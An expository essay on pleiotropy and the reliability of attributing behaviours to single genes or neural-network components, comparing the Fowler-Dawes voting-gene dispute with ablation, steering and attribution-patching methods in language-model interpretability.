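# Pleiotropy and the trustworthiness of single-unit attributions in neural networks

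## What it means to trace a behaviour to a gene, a neuron or a feature

An attribution is a claim that one part of a system is responsible for something the system does. Geneticists make attributions when they link a version of a gene to asthma or, in a case that political scientists disputed in 2012, to voting. Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial neural networks produce their outputs, make them when they report that a particular neuron in a language model controls the choice between "is" and "are". Many genes that influence one trait also influence others, which geneticists call pleiotropy, and many parts of a neural network likewise contribute to more than one behaviour. How much this undermines an attribution depends on what it claims and how researchers arrived at it.

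### Genes, variants and traits

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass on to their children. Most genes code for a protein, and humans have about 20,000 of these protein-coding genes. A place where the DNA sequence differs between people is a variant, and each version of the sequence at that place is an allele. Everyone inherits two alleles at a given location, one from each parent, and the pair is their genotype there. A trait, or phenotype, is an observable characteristic such as height or blood type. These definitions come from the *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* of the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Researchers who study behaviour extend "trait" to include things like voting in elections.

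Researchers run association studies to connect genotypes with traits. *Genetics of asthma* describes the common case-control design, in which researchers compare people who have a disease with healthy controls. If an allele is more frequent in one group than in the other, they call it associated with the disease. They may test a candidate gene, chosen because its known biology suggests a role, or they may run a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests variants across the whole genome, often more than 500,000 of them, without any prior guess.

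Studies usually report the size of an association as an odds ratio. *Statistics decrypted*, a review of statistical practice, works through an example with 100 smokers, 20 of whom develop lung cancer, and 100 non-smokers, 5 of whom do. The odds are the number who fall ill divided by the number who do not, which is 20/80, or 0.25, for the smokers and 5/95, or about 0.053, for the non-smokers. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.75. The smokers' risk is only 4 times as high, so odds ratios and risk ratios are not interchangeable. The arithmetic is the same for comparing carriers of an allele with non-carriers, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the odds are the same in both groups.

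Chance alone will push the odds ratio in a sample away from 1, so researchers also report a p-value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define it as the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the one observed, if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. Those assumptions include the hypothesis under test, usually that there is no effect. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as "statistically significant". The p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found this misreading and others like it widespread across 55 studies of more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the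 result for its small p-value. Greenland and colleagues warn that when someone did, the p-value can be small even if there is no effect.

If researchers running a GWAS test 500,000 variants that have no effect, each at the 0.05 level, about 25,000 will pass by chance. Geneticists therefore use a much stricter threshold, commonly 5 × 10⁻⁸, but this does not prevent confounding by ancestry. If one subpopulation carries an allele more often and also has a higher rate of a disease because of its diet, the allele will correlate with the disease across the whole sample without contributing to it. *Effect of population stratification on the identification of significant single-nucleotide polymorphisms* describes corrections that use other genetic markers to estimate which subpopulation each person belongs to.

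Height is a polygenic trait, meaning that many genes each influence it slightly. Pleiotropy is the reverse, where one gene influences several traits. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* defines it more strictly, as a single mutation having several effects. Many writers refer to a single gene instead, which could also cover two variants in the same gene with one effect each. Geneticists also distinguish vertical from horizontal pleiotropy, and *HOPS*, which introduces a score for the horizontal kind, illustrates the difference with cholesterol. In vertical pleiotropy, one trait causes the other. A variant that raises LDL cholesterol also raises the risk of coronary artery disease, probably because the cholesterol itself does the harm, so any variant that raises LDL should raise the risk too. In horizontal pleiotropy, the variant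 affects the two traits by separate routes.

Pleiotropy is the norm in the genome. *Genome-Wide Assessment of Pleiotropy Across >1000 Traits from Global Biobanks* groups genetic associations with up to 1,167 traits, in about 1.8 million people, into 2,624 regions of DNA. About 80% of the regions were linked to more than one trait, and the median region was linked to six. A region can hold several variants that people tend to inherit together, so traits linked to the same region may have different causes. In 72% of regions, however, there was strong evidence that a single variant affected at least two traits. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* counts genes instead of regions, and reports that 64% of the genes implicated by genome-wide association studies are pleiotropic.

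### Neurons, heads, blocks and features

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. At each position in the text it holds a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, passes the sum through a simple non-linear function and outputs one number, its activation. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, for instance from a subject to the place where the verb will come. A layer block is all the neurons or all the heads in one layer. Pythia-1b, a small open model, has 16 layers with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons in each, for a total of 128 heads and 131,072 neurons.

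The activations in a layer form a list of numbers, which marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers call a direction in that space a feature when they take it to represent one thing. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly that thing is present. For example, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that the outputs of one attention head in Google's Gemma 2B separate along a single direction according to whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. A "component" is any part to which researchers attribute a behaviour, whether a neuron, a head, a block or a feature.

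Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons. AISafety.info, an introductory site, describes a neuron in an image model that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If the neuron were detecting a quality that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, it should also activate on snakes and ferrets. When researchers ran this kind of experiment, they found that only cats and cars activated the neuron.

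Researchers often look for features directly by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network whose input is the list of activations from one place in the network being studied. It converts this list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, using the non-zero entries as the weights. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many entries at once. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it most.

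### Four ways of attributing a behaviour

The simplest method is to run a model on many texts, record a component's activation and look for what correlates with it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports neurons in pythia-1b that activate strongly on plural subjects and much more weakly on singular ones, and calls them plural detectors. Like a genetic association study, this kind of evidence shows that two things occur together, but it would look the same if no later part of the network used the neuron.

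Ablation goes further: researchers remove the component's contribution and measure what changes. They may set the activation to zero or, in mean ablation, to its average over many texts. Yao and colleagues measured grammatical agreement by the gap in log probability between the right and the wrong verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They defined necessity as the share of this gap that disappears under mean ablation. Ablating a set of 18 neurons and one attention head reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so the set was 78% necessary; the head alone accounted for 67%. The replacement value may never occur when the model runs normally, so some of the damage can come from the unusual value itself.

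In steering, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, so h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took a subject-number direction found in English sentences and applied it to Spanish ones. Adding it turned the model's singular verbs plural, and subtracting it did the reverse, while the top predictions other than verbs stayed mostly the same. This is good evidence that the direction can control verb number, but weaker evidence of how much the model relies on it without steering, because the experimenters choose α to get a result.

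Attribution patching approximates a more laborious experiment called activation patching, in which researchers run the model on one sentence but replace a component's activation with its value on a contrasting sentence, say with "key" changed to "keys". If a is the original activation, δ the difference between the two values and M the output of interest, the effect of the swap is M(a + δ) − M(a). Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) note in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that every component needs its own intervention on every prompt. This is impractical in a large model because it has so many components. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect as δ times the gradient of M at a, which is the rate at which the output changes for a small change in the activation. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, two forward passes and one backward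 pass through the network yield an estimate for every component on a pair of prompts.

The estimate is based on a straight-line approximation of the network's response. If the verb gap falls by 0.5 per unit of activation and the swap would add 4 units, the estimated fall is 2, but if the gap stops falling after the first unit, the true fall is only 0.5. Such errors are common. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated with measured effects for connections between components and found that the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested fourteen combinations of model and task and found that the average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, the method recovered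 95% of the 20 heads that mattered most on one task, but it underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. The method is therefore reasonable for shortlisting components but too unreliable to settle a claim about one of them. Yao and colleagues used a related gradient method this way, to propose neurons that they then tested by intervention.

### Effect, specificity and function

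Suppose a team says that neuron N in a language model "handles subject-verb agreement". This could mean that changing N changes agreement (an effect claim), that N matters more for agreement than for other behaviours (a specificity claim), or that N's role is to produce agreement (a function claim).

Suppose the verb gap on the team's test sentences is 3.0, which makes the right verb about 20 times as probable as the wrong one, and mean ablation of N reduces the gap to 1.2. The effect claim is then true for those sentences, but it may not hold for sentences with a different structure. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) found two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence.

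The team then tests other behaviours and finds that removing N also makes the model 60% worse at closing quotation marks, recalling capital cities and continuing lists. N affects agreement because it affects everything, so the claim that it is specific to agreement is false. Something similar happens in pythia-1b, where Yao and colleagues left the first layer's block of neurons out of their analysis of agreement because ablating it was "globally destructive".

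Suppose instead that ablating N barely affects the other behaviours, except that the choice between "it" and "they" gets 20% worse. Agreement gets 60% worse, which is still a much larger effect, so the specificity claim holds for the behaviours tested. But recordings then show that N activates on every plural noun, including objects that no verb has to agree with. N registers that a noun is plural, and agreement is the behaviour that uses this information most, so the function claim is false. To defend a function claim, the team would need to explain the steps by which the model gets from subject to verb, and where N fits among them. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction between two claims about a model. One is that it finds the subject, identifies its number and then picks the matching verb. The other is that a certain set of neurons encodes the number. Ablation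 results are mainly evidence about where the neurons are, and claims about the steps need further argument.

Pleiotropy affects each claim differently. It does not contradict an effect claim, because removing N still shrinks the verb gap even if N also influences pronouns. If the only evidence is a correlation, a long list of other correlations may be a reason for suspicion. For a specificity claim, the sizes of the other effects matter more than their number, so a single larger side effect refutes the claim but fifty small ones do not.

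The function claim is the most vulnerable to pleiotropy, because every further effect is another candidate for what the component does. Sometimes one description covers all the effects, as "registers plural nouns" covers those on both verbs and pronouns, and the attribution holds once it is reworded. The cholesterol variant needs the same correction, since it does affect heart disease but affects LDL more directly. In other cases, such as the neuron for cats and cars, no single description fits. Even solid evidence that the component produces one of its effects then doesn't support the claim that it exists to produce that effect.

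## The case for distrust: genes linked to voting are linked to much else

In *Two Genes Predict Voter Turnout* (2008), James Fowler and Christopher Dawes reported the first links between specific genes and a political behaviour. Earlier twin studies had suggested that voting is partly heritable. In one sample from Los Angeles County, genetic differences accounted for 53% of the variation in turnout. Twin studies compare relatives without examining their DNA, so they cannot identify the genes responsible, and Fowler and Dawes set out to find some of them. In *Candidate Genes and Political Behavior* (2012), Charney and English rejected the result, partly because other researchers had linked the same few genes to a very long list of other traits.

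### The voting study

Both genes affect serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The 5-HTT gene codes for a transporter that returns serotonin to the cell that released it, and the MAOA gene codes for an enzyme that then breaks it down. Cells are thought to read some common versions of each gene more actively than others. Earlier studies had linked the less active versions to antisocial behaviour. Fowler and Dawes saw voting as prosocial, and also suspected that people who find social conflict painful may stay at home rather than risk seeing their candidate lose. They therefore predicted that people with the more active versions would vote more.

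The data came from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, known as Add Health, a US survey that began in schools in 1994–95. The survey team interviewed participants again in 2001–02, when they were 18 to 26, and collected DNA from 2,574 of them, most of whom had a sibling in the sample. Of the participants, 45.7% said they had voted in the 2000 presidential election.

Among 2,273 people, those with the high-activity version of the MAOA gene had 1.26 times the odds of voting (p = 0.03), after adjustment for age, sex and race. Switching everyone from the low- to the high-activity version is estimated to raise turnout by about 5 percentage points. The 5-HTT gene was not associated with voting by itself (odds ratio 1.00, p = 0.99), but it was in combination with religious attendance (odds ratio 1.58, p = 0.01, 2,265 people). Among regular attenders, switching from the "short"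 version to the more active "long" version is estimated to raise turnout by about 10 points.

The figure of 1.58 is the factor by which the gene's odds ratio grows with each step in attendance, which Fowler and Dawes coded as −1 for never, 0 for up to once a month and 1 for more often. The odds ratio for the long version was 0.97 at the middle level, so it is an estimated 1.5 for frequent attenders (0.97 × 1.58) and 0.6 for people who never attend (0.97 ÷ 1.58). Fowler and Dawes's theory does not explain why the long version would make non-attenders less likely to vote. The reversal may come from fitting a straight line through three levels of attendance, but it makes the finding harder to interpret than it appears from the 10-point estimate.

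"Two Genes Predict Voter Turnout" is more cautious than its title. It says that it can show association but not causation, that there is probably no single "voting gene", and that the results need replication before anyone treats them as more than suggestive. It still discusses the genes as influences on turnout, which is a claim about their effect based on a correlation.

### The reanalysis

Charney and English re-examined the same survey data and disputed four choices in the analysis, including how it defined voting. The measure was a young adult's answer to one question about one election, and people often say they voted when they did not. A gene that made people more eager to look like good citizens could therefore be mistaken for a gene that made them vote. Fowler and Dawes had acknowledged this problem, but pointed to twin research in which the genetic component was about as large for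 official voting records as for self-reports.

Another was ancestry, which the original analysis adjusted for using broad categories of self-reported race. Of the white participants, 53.4% had the high-activity MAOA genotype and 44.6% said they had voted, compared with 33.2% and 52.5% of the black participants. Without the adjustment, these differences would have hidden the reported association, because the group in which the high-activity genotype was less common reported voting more. But ancestry also varies within each category, and the adjustment cannot remove confounding from that variation.

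The coding of genotypes mattered too. MAOA lies on the X chromosome, so men have one copy and women have two. Fowler and Dawes counted women with one high and one low copy as "low". For 5-HTT they did the opposite, counting people with one long and one short copy as "long". They cited earlier studies for both decisions, but an equally defensible grouping would have moved many people to the other side of the comparison. That could easily have raised the p-value from 0.03 to above the usual 0.05 threshold.

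The last dispute was about siblings, who share genes and an upbringing, so they are not independent observations. The original model included a term for each family to account for this. Charney and English instead drew 500 samples of only unrelated people and averaged the results. Charney said in *Two genes do not make a voter* (2012), a statement from Duke University, that no association remained between either gene and turnout after this and their other corrections.

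That result weakens the original finding but does not show that the effect is zero. The 2,329 eligible participants came from 1,371 families, so a sample of unrelated people could include at most 1,371. In a sample that small, an unchanged odds ratio of 1.26 would have a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1. Some loss of significance was therefore likely even if the association was real. Fowler and Dawes published a reply and a replication in 2013.

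### The breadth of the list

The reanalysis applies to one study, but Charney and English's points about what they call "overabundance" and "serendipity" apply to every study that used the same genes. They compiled a table of traits that researchers had linked to four genes, including MAOA and 5-HTT. The traits ranged from credit card debt to periodontal disease. The table also listed studies that had looked for the same associations without finding them. For example, a well-known 2003 paper reported that the 5-HTT variant changed how strongly stressful events led to depression, but a 2007 paper found no such interaction in two community surveys.

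In *Genopolitics*, a reply posted on a political theorist's blog, Charney (2012) updated the list of traits and outcomes linked to a single MAOA variant. The list has about 50 entries, including alcoholism, bone mineral density, contraception use, gout, intelligence, restless legs syndrome, success as a Wall Street professional and sudden infant death syndrome. "How could one common gene variant possibly predict so many diverse behaviors?" he asked in the Duke statement.

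The argument behind the question is that the variant can't plausibly influence all these traits, so many of the reported associations are false. The link with voting rests on the same kind of evidence as the others, so it deserves the same doubt. The passage's other arguments don't depend on pleiotropy, but this one fails if one variant can have dozens of effects.

Fifty effects would be unusual compared with the median of six traits per region in the biobank study, but Charney's list may make them seem more implausible than they are. Many of its entries overlap, such as alcoholism and binge drinking, or anorexia and bulimia, and a variant that affected one would probably be associated with the other. The list also mixes diseases, personality scores and laboratory measurements, so it looks more miscellaneous than a list of underlying causes would.

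The gene's links to so many traits would be more believable if it affected a single inner trait that in turn affected all the others. Geneticists call this an intermediate trait, or endophenotype. The pattern would be vertical pleiotropy, as with LDL cholesterol and heart disease. Fowler and Dawes had suggested a trait of this kind, a general tendency towards sociable and cooperative behaviour that the serotonin system supports.

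Charney and English did not accept an intermediate trait as the explanation, and the evidence for sociability was thin because the voting study did not measure it. Sociability might connect voting with cooperativeness or social phobia, but it does not explain the genes' links to gout or bone density. Fowler and Dawes did test party identification, income, verbal ability and college attendance as possible intermediates, and ruled them out because neither gene was significantly associated with any of them.

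Some of the studies that Charney and English cite also conflict with the proposed chain of causes. The first step is that the high-activity version of MAOA produces more of the enzyme in the brain, but a 2007 study of healthy men found that enzyme activity in the brain did not correspond to their genotype. The next step is that the high-activity version makes people less sensitive to social stress, but a 1999 study found that this version was unusually common among women with panic disorder. Neither study rules out an effect on voting by some other route. But an intermediate trait can explain 50 associations only if the early steps are correct and the associations are in compatible directions.

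The failed replications are better evidence than the length of the list. According to Charney, for every study that showed an association, another showed none. If a variant had no effect, only about one study in 20 would find an association at the 0.05 level. Taken literally, then, an even split would require 18 of the 19 negative studies to go unpublished, or researchers to try several analyses and report the one that worked. Alternatively, some of the effects may be real but too small for most studies to detect. The ratio alone is not enough to tell which of these happened, and the answer probably differs from trait to trait.

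### The genes that the survey had measured

"Serendipity" refers to the coincidence that, out of all human genes, the ones that supposedly explained voting, debt and much else were among the few the survey had measured. Charney and English count eight measured genes, while Fowler and Dawes counted six genetic markers in the data they used. Slides from Add Health name the six genes for the sibling sample: MAOA, the serotonin transporter gene, three genes for the transport or detection of dopamine, and CYP2A6, which codes for a liver enzyme. The survey team later added more.

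The survey's researchers chose eight genes that other scientists already suspected of influencing behaviour, which is also why the genes appealed to Fowler and Dawes. If exactly two genes out of 25,000 determined whether people vote, the chance that eight genes picked at random would include both is about one in 11 million. If the scientists' suspicions were well founded, finding both among the eight is a much smaller coincidence than that figure implies. But if the suspicions came from earlier studies with the same weaknesses, the choice of genes was little better than chance.

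Charney's own explanation was "data mining on a massive scale". Several large surveys had recorded hundreds of facts about each participant but only the same five or six genes. A researcher using these surveys to study debt, contraception or voting could test only those genes, at almost no cost. The same genes would then keep appearing in the literature whatever the underlying biology.

This argument from availability does not depend on pleiotropy. Even if each gene had been tied to only one trait, the limited choice of genes would still have determined which ones could be discovered. The argument also undermines a different claim, that MAOA stands out, because nobody had compared it with the thousands of genes the survey left unmeasured. It gives no direct reason to deny that MAOA affects voting, since researchers who can look at only eight genes will make all their discoveries, true or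 false, among those eight.

### Ten thousand behaviours and one threshold

Easy testing can produce many false positives. Charney and English asked readers to imagine researchers testing a genetic variant against 10,000 behaviours. Even if the variant affected none of them, about 500 would appear linked to it at the 0.05 level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. Here the corrected threshold is 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or 0.000005. The p-value of 0.03 for MAOA is 6,000 times that threshold, and the p-value of 0.01 for 5-HTT and religious attendance is 2,000 times it.

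The figure of 10,000 is open to dispute. Fowler and Dawes studied one behaviour and gave their reasons for expecting a link. They had four main hypotheses, since they tested each gene both by itself and in combination with attendance. Dividing 0.05 by four gives a threshold of 0.0125. The combination with 5-HTT narrowly meets this threshold but the result for MAOA does not, so even on the count most favourable to the paper, half of the title's claim is not significant after an ordinary correction.

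The larger number makes more sense for the research community as a whole. Dozens of teams used the same surveys and reported the associations they found, and journals were less likely to publish null results. Even if each team had run a single honest test, the published literature would still be a selection of the smallest p-values, which is what Greenland and colleagues warned about. Readers cannot correct for this because they do not know how many tests went unreported.

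A threshold of 0.000005 can also exclude real effects. With the precision of the MAOA analysis, an odds ratio would need to be almost 1.6 to pass. For an odds ratio of 1.26 to pass, the survey would have needed roughly 9,000 participants, about four times as many as it had. A real but modest effect would therefore be expected to fail the corrected test in a sample of this size. Because the MAOA result failed, the study cannot support the attribution by itself. How many such findings are nonetheless true depends on how many of the tested links are real.

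Multiple testing is a problem with or without pleiotropy. If researchers had tested 10,000 behaviours and published only the result for voting, readers would have no long list to make them suspicious, but the result would be just as weak. For this problem, the list in Charney and English's table matters only as a clue to how much testing researchers had done.

### Many genes for one trait

The remaining argument is the reverse, that many genes influence one trait. In the Duke statement, Charney described a growing consensus that differences in thousands of genes, interacting with one another and with the environment, influence complex heritable traits. The claim that one or two genes predict voting does not fit that consensus.

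Fowler and Dawes also expected a "likely large" set of genes to influence political participation, and saw their two as part of it. The difference they estimated for MAOA, 5 percentage points between two groups of similar size, accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in reported turnout. It would take well over a hundred such genes to make up the 53% from the twin study.

The conflict is over the size of each effect. If thousands of genes influence voting, a typical one has an odds ratio very close to 1, and a survey of 2,273 people will nearly always fail to detect it. In the MAOA analysis, an estimated odds ratio between 1 and about 1.2 would not have been significant, so a variant with a true odds ratio of 1.05 could have reached significance only if chance had exaggerated its effect. The polygenic argument is therefore a good reason to think the MAOA estimate of 1.26 is too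 high, even if MAOA has some influence on voting.

This argument does not require pleiotropy, and it is in tension with the two that Charney and English named. If each of 1,000 behaviours were influenced by 2,000 of 20,000 genes, there would be two million links between genes and behaviours, an average of 100 per gene. Being linked to 50 traits would then be unremarkable. The coincidence would also be unsurprising, because if one gene in ten influences voting, the chance that at least one of eight randomly chosen genes does so is about 57%. Breadth and serendipity are strong evidence against the claim that a few genes are decisive for behaviour, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a gene has one small effect among many.

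For evidence that behaviour is polygenic, Charney and English turned to fruit flies, in which researchers can control breeding and alter genes. In *A transcriptional network associated with natural variation in Drosophila aggressive behavior* (2009), Edwards, Ayroles and colleagues put males from each of 40 inbred lines together in groups of eight and counted their aggressive encounters over two minutes. The averages for the lines ranged from 3.3 to 76.9. The researchers found 266 candidate genes whose activity or DNA sequence varied with aggression across the lines. If such a simple behaviour in a simple animal involves hundreds of genes, two genes seem unlikely to explain much about voter turnout.

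The flies also illustrate why a single gene's effect may not carry over from one population to another. Genetic differences accounted for 78% of the variation in aggression among the inbred lines. If the effects of individual genes added up, that figure would imply a heritability of 0.64 in the original population. When researchers bred flies from that population for high or low aggression, the response implied a heritability of only about 0.09. Edwards and colleagues concluded that many of the variants are recessive, so that a fly needs two copies to show the effect, or that their effects depend on other genes.

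Charney and English use the word "pleiotropic" to describe the genes behind aggression in these flies, not to name their objection to the voting study. The fly researchers use it the same way. *Quantitative Genomics of Aggressive Behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, a 2006 study by some of them, has a table of "pleiotropic candidate genes", meaning genes with proven functions in other processes. Among the 266 candidate genes identified in 2009, more than half of those with known functions are involved in metabolism and about a quarter in development.

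The list of 266 also has a multiple-testing problem. Edwards and colleagues found 133 genes whose activity was associated with aggression at the 0.01 level, out of 7,508 whose activity varied between the lines. If they tested all 7,508, about 75 would have passed by chance. Only 26 of the 266 had also appeared in the 2006 study, no more than expected by chance. Many of these attributions would also be doubtful by the standards that Charney and English applied to MAOA.

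But the fly researchers could run a test that the political scientists could not. They compared flies with mutations in 12 of the 266 genes to otherwise genetically identical flies. Nine of the mutations changed aggression; seven increased it and two reduced it. In the 2006 study, 15 of 19 mutations had changed aggression. The nine genes include *skuld*, which also has roles in metabolism and development, and *Gap1*, which also has roles in cell division and the formation of sensory organs. These other functions did not prevent the mutations from affecting aggression. The experiments do not establish that natural variants of the same genes have the same effect, since a mutation that disrupts a gene is a much bigger change than a common variant. The researchers also did not report how often mutations in randomly chosen genes would have changed aggression, so it is unclear how much of the success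 is due to the original scan.

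## The case for keeping the attribution: one gene can have many real effects

Fowler and Dawes (2013), in *In Defense of Genopolitics*, replied that a serotonin gene ought to affect many traits, so a long list of links to other traits is no reason to doubt its link to voting. They also repeated their analysis on about 9,300 new people, and the results supported the finding for 5-HTT but not the one for MAOA.

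### Why a serotonin gene should have many effects

Fowler and Dawes used the term pleiotropy for what Charney and English called overabundance. Most of the body's serotonin is in the gut rather than the brain, and several other tissues respond to it. A variant that changes how quickly cells reabsorb serotonin could therefore affect mood, digestion and much else. On this view, it would be more surprising if a serotonin gene influenced only voting than if it had many effects.

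Knock-out experiments on mice, in which researchers disable a gene and compare the altered mice with otherwise similar ones, support this. Fowler and Dawes pointed out that mice without the serotonin transporter gene differ from normal mice in many ways. This is better evidence than a list of human associations, because the researchers made the change themselves, so differences in ancestry or upbringing cannot explain the result. It largely answers Charney's question of how one gene variant could predict such diverse behaviours. However, a knock-out removes the transporter entirely, while the long and short human versions of the gene are thought to differ only in how much of it cells make. The experiments show that the gene can affect many traits, but a common variant probably has a far smaller effect on any one of them than a knock-out does, and may have none.

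Fowler and Dawes also compared genes with sex. Men and women differ on average in many political behaviours, and nobody treats the number of differences as a reason to doubt each one. This answers the argument from breadth, but researchers can establish a sex difference much more easily than a genetic one. Almost every survey records sex, and the share of boys and girls hardly varies with the parents' ancestry, so there is little of the confounding that affects genetic studies. Sex also explains little by itself, since a turnout gap between men and women could come from income, upbringing or working hours. The comparison therefore helps to defend the claim that a gene predicts voting, or even affects it, but it doesn't support the claim that influencing voting is what the gene does.

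Fowler and Dawes answered the charge of serendipity by saying that the survey's designers had chosen these genes because they had already shown promise in research on behaviour. Researchers have since tested the genes favoured in depression research and found them no more strongly associated with depression than the rest of the genome.

### The replication and the rejoinder

These arguments remove a reason to disbelieve the voting result, but they are not evidence that it is true. The replication could provide such evidence. Among its 9,300 new subjects, the combination of 5-HTT and church attendance again predicted turnout. MAOA did not, and Fowler and Dawes called their earlier MAOA result a probable false positive.

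The new sample was about four times as large as the old one. If the true odds ratio for MAOA had been 1.26, as in the original study, and the two samples were otherwise alike, the replication would have had about a 99% chance of reaching significance. If the true odds ratio had been 1.05, the chance would have been only about 15%. The failed replication is therefore strong evidence against the effect that Fowler and Dawes first reported, but weak evidence against the very small effect that a polygenic view of voting would predict.

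Both genes had long lists of reported links, so the length of the list did not indicate which finding would last. The correction for four hypotheses was a better indicator, since only the 5-HTT combination had passed it in 2008.

In their 2013 rejoinder, *Genopolitics and the Science of Genetics*, Charney and English welcomed the retreat on MAOA but rejected the 5-HTT finding, arguing that ancestry and omitted variables had probably produced it. An omitted variable here is anything else associated with both churchgoing and voting, such as a habit of volunteering. Replication helps rule out flukes, which would recur in the same direction in only about one replication in 40, but it offers little protection against ancestry or omitted variables, because a confounder present in both samples will produce the same false result each time.

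Ancestry can create a false combination effect even when the analysis adjusts for it. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, and the gene has no effect in either. In group A, 90% of people carry the long version, and regular churchgoing raises turnout by 20 percentage points, perhaps because the churches organise voters. In group B, 60% carry the long version, and churchgoing raises turnout by 10 points. If people in both groups attend church equally often, 60% of all long carriers belong to group A, so churchgoing raises carriers' turnout by 16 points on average. Only 20% of non-carriers belong to group A, so churchgoing raises their turnout by 12 points on average, and the gene appears to strengthen the effect of churchgoing by 4 points.

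Adding a term for each group to the model only lets average turnout differ between groups, so it does not solve this problem. The model also needs a term that lets the effect of churchgoing differ between groups, and many candidate-gene studies left such terms out. The 5-HTT gene is also difficult because some populations have extra-long versions that researchers did not find in white or Native American samples, so "long" and "short" may not mean the same thing in every group.

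A separate team tested 5-HTT on a new dataset that included official voting records as well as self-reports. Their results agreed with Fowler and Dawes on 5-HTT but supported several of Charney and English's criticisms. The official records help address the criticism about self-reported voting, but not the one about ancestry, which could be related to actual voting as easily as to reported voting.

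Comparing siblings would be a better test. Full siblings share their ancestry, and each inherits one of each parent's two alleles at random. If siblings with the long version responded more strongly to churchgoing than siblings without it, neither ancestry nor the family's habits could easily explain the difference. Such a study would need many pairs who differ in genotype, probably far more than the original survey contained. Until someone runs it, confounding remains a plausible explanation for the 5-HTT finding, though chance is an unlikely one.

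### Shared routes, separate routes and misleading neighbours

"Pleiotropy" can refer to quite different situations, and the defence works better for some than for others. Smoking is a useful example because its genetics are unusually clear. *The genetic architecture of economic and political preferences* (Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues, 2012) notes that smoking has large, replicated associations with variants in CHRNA3, a gene for a receptor that responds to nicotine.

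Suppose one of these variants is also associated with lung disease. If the pleiotropy is vertical and the smoke does the damage, the association should be absent among people who have never smoked, and a variant that raises smoking twice as much should raise the risk of disease about twice as much. If it is horizontal and the receptor affects lung tissue directly, the association should also appear in people who have never smoked. Adjusting for the number of cigarettes people report is a weaker test because the reports are inaccurate, so some of the vertical effect will remain after the adjustment and look like a horizontal one.

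In both cases the variant affects lung disease, so the claim that it has an effect is true. But persuading carriers not to smoke would remove the risk only if the variant acts through smoking.

Likewise, a serotonin gene could affect turnout without making people more sociable, for example by affecting their health and so how easily they get to the polls. The attribution to the gene would still be correct, even though Fowler and Dawes's explanation through sociability would be wrong.

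An association test can also implicate a variant that merely lies near the one responsible, as *Results of a “GWAS Plus”*, a genome-wide study of cognitive ability, explains. The measured variant may then affect neither trait. Parents pass on DNA in long segments, so variants close together on a chromosome are rarely separated, even over many generations. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. If 90% of chromosomes with variant A also carry variant B, compared with 10% of those without A, then A will appear to have 80% of B's effect even if it does nothing.

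Of the three situations, only this one makes the effect claim about the measured variant false, since changing A would change nothing. It can also make pleiotropy look more common than it is. If B affects one trait and another neighbour, C, affects a second, A will seem to affect both. But neighbours cannot account for most of the overlap between traits, since the biobank study found strong evidence in most regions that a single variant affected at least two traits.

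Pleiotropy causes serious problems when researchers use a gene to study something else. Economists sometimes use a variant as a natural experiment, or "instrument", to estimate how one trait affects another. Suppose carriers of a variant smoke two more cigarettes a day than other people and complete 0.1 fewer years of schooling. If the variant affects schooling only through smoking, each daily cigarette reduces schooling by 0.05 years. If half of the difference in schooling arises by a separate route, the true reduction is 0.025 years and the estimate is twice as large as it should be. Benjamin and colleagues warn that researchers must understand all the behaviours associated with a variant for it to be a valid instrument. The variant's total effect on schooling is 0.1 years in either case, so the separate route undermines the conclusion about smoking but not the attribution to the variant.

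### What larger studies found

The 2013 exchange concerned two genes and one behaviour. Studies of other traits tested its broader assumption that common variants have effects large enough to detect in a few hundred or a few thousand people.

Benjamin, Dawes and colleagues looked for genetic variants that influence educational attainment and nine economic and political preferences, such as patience, trust and attitudes to immigration. Their data on preferences came from roughly 2,400 to 3,200 Swedish twins. No variant reached the genome-wide threshold for any of the ten traits. The study could reliably detect a variant that explained at least 1.25% of the variation in a preference. If ten variants across the nine preferences had each explained 0.75%, it would have had more than a 90% chance of finding at least one. But it could still have missed an effect as small as the 0.25% that the voting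 study implied for MAOA.

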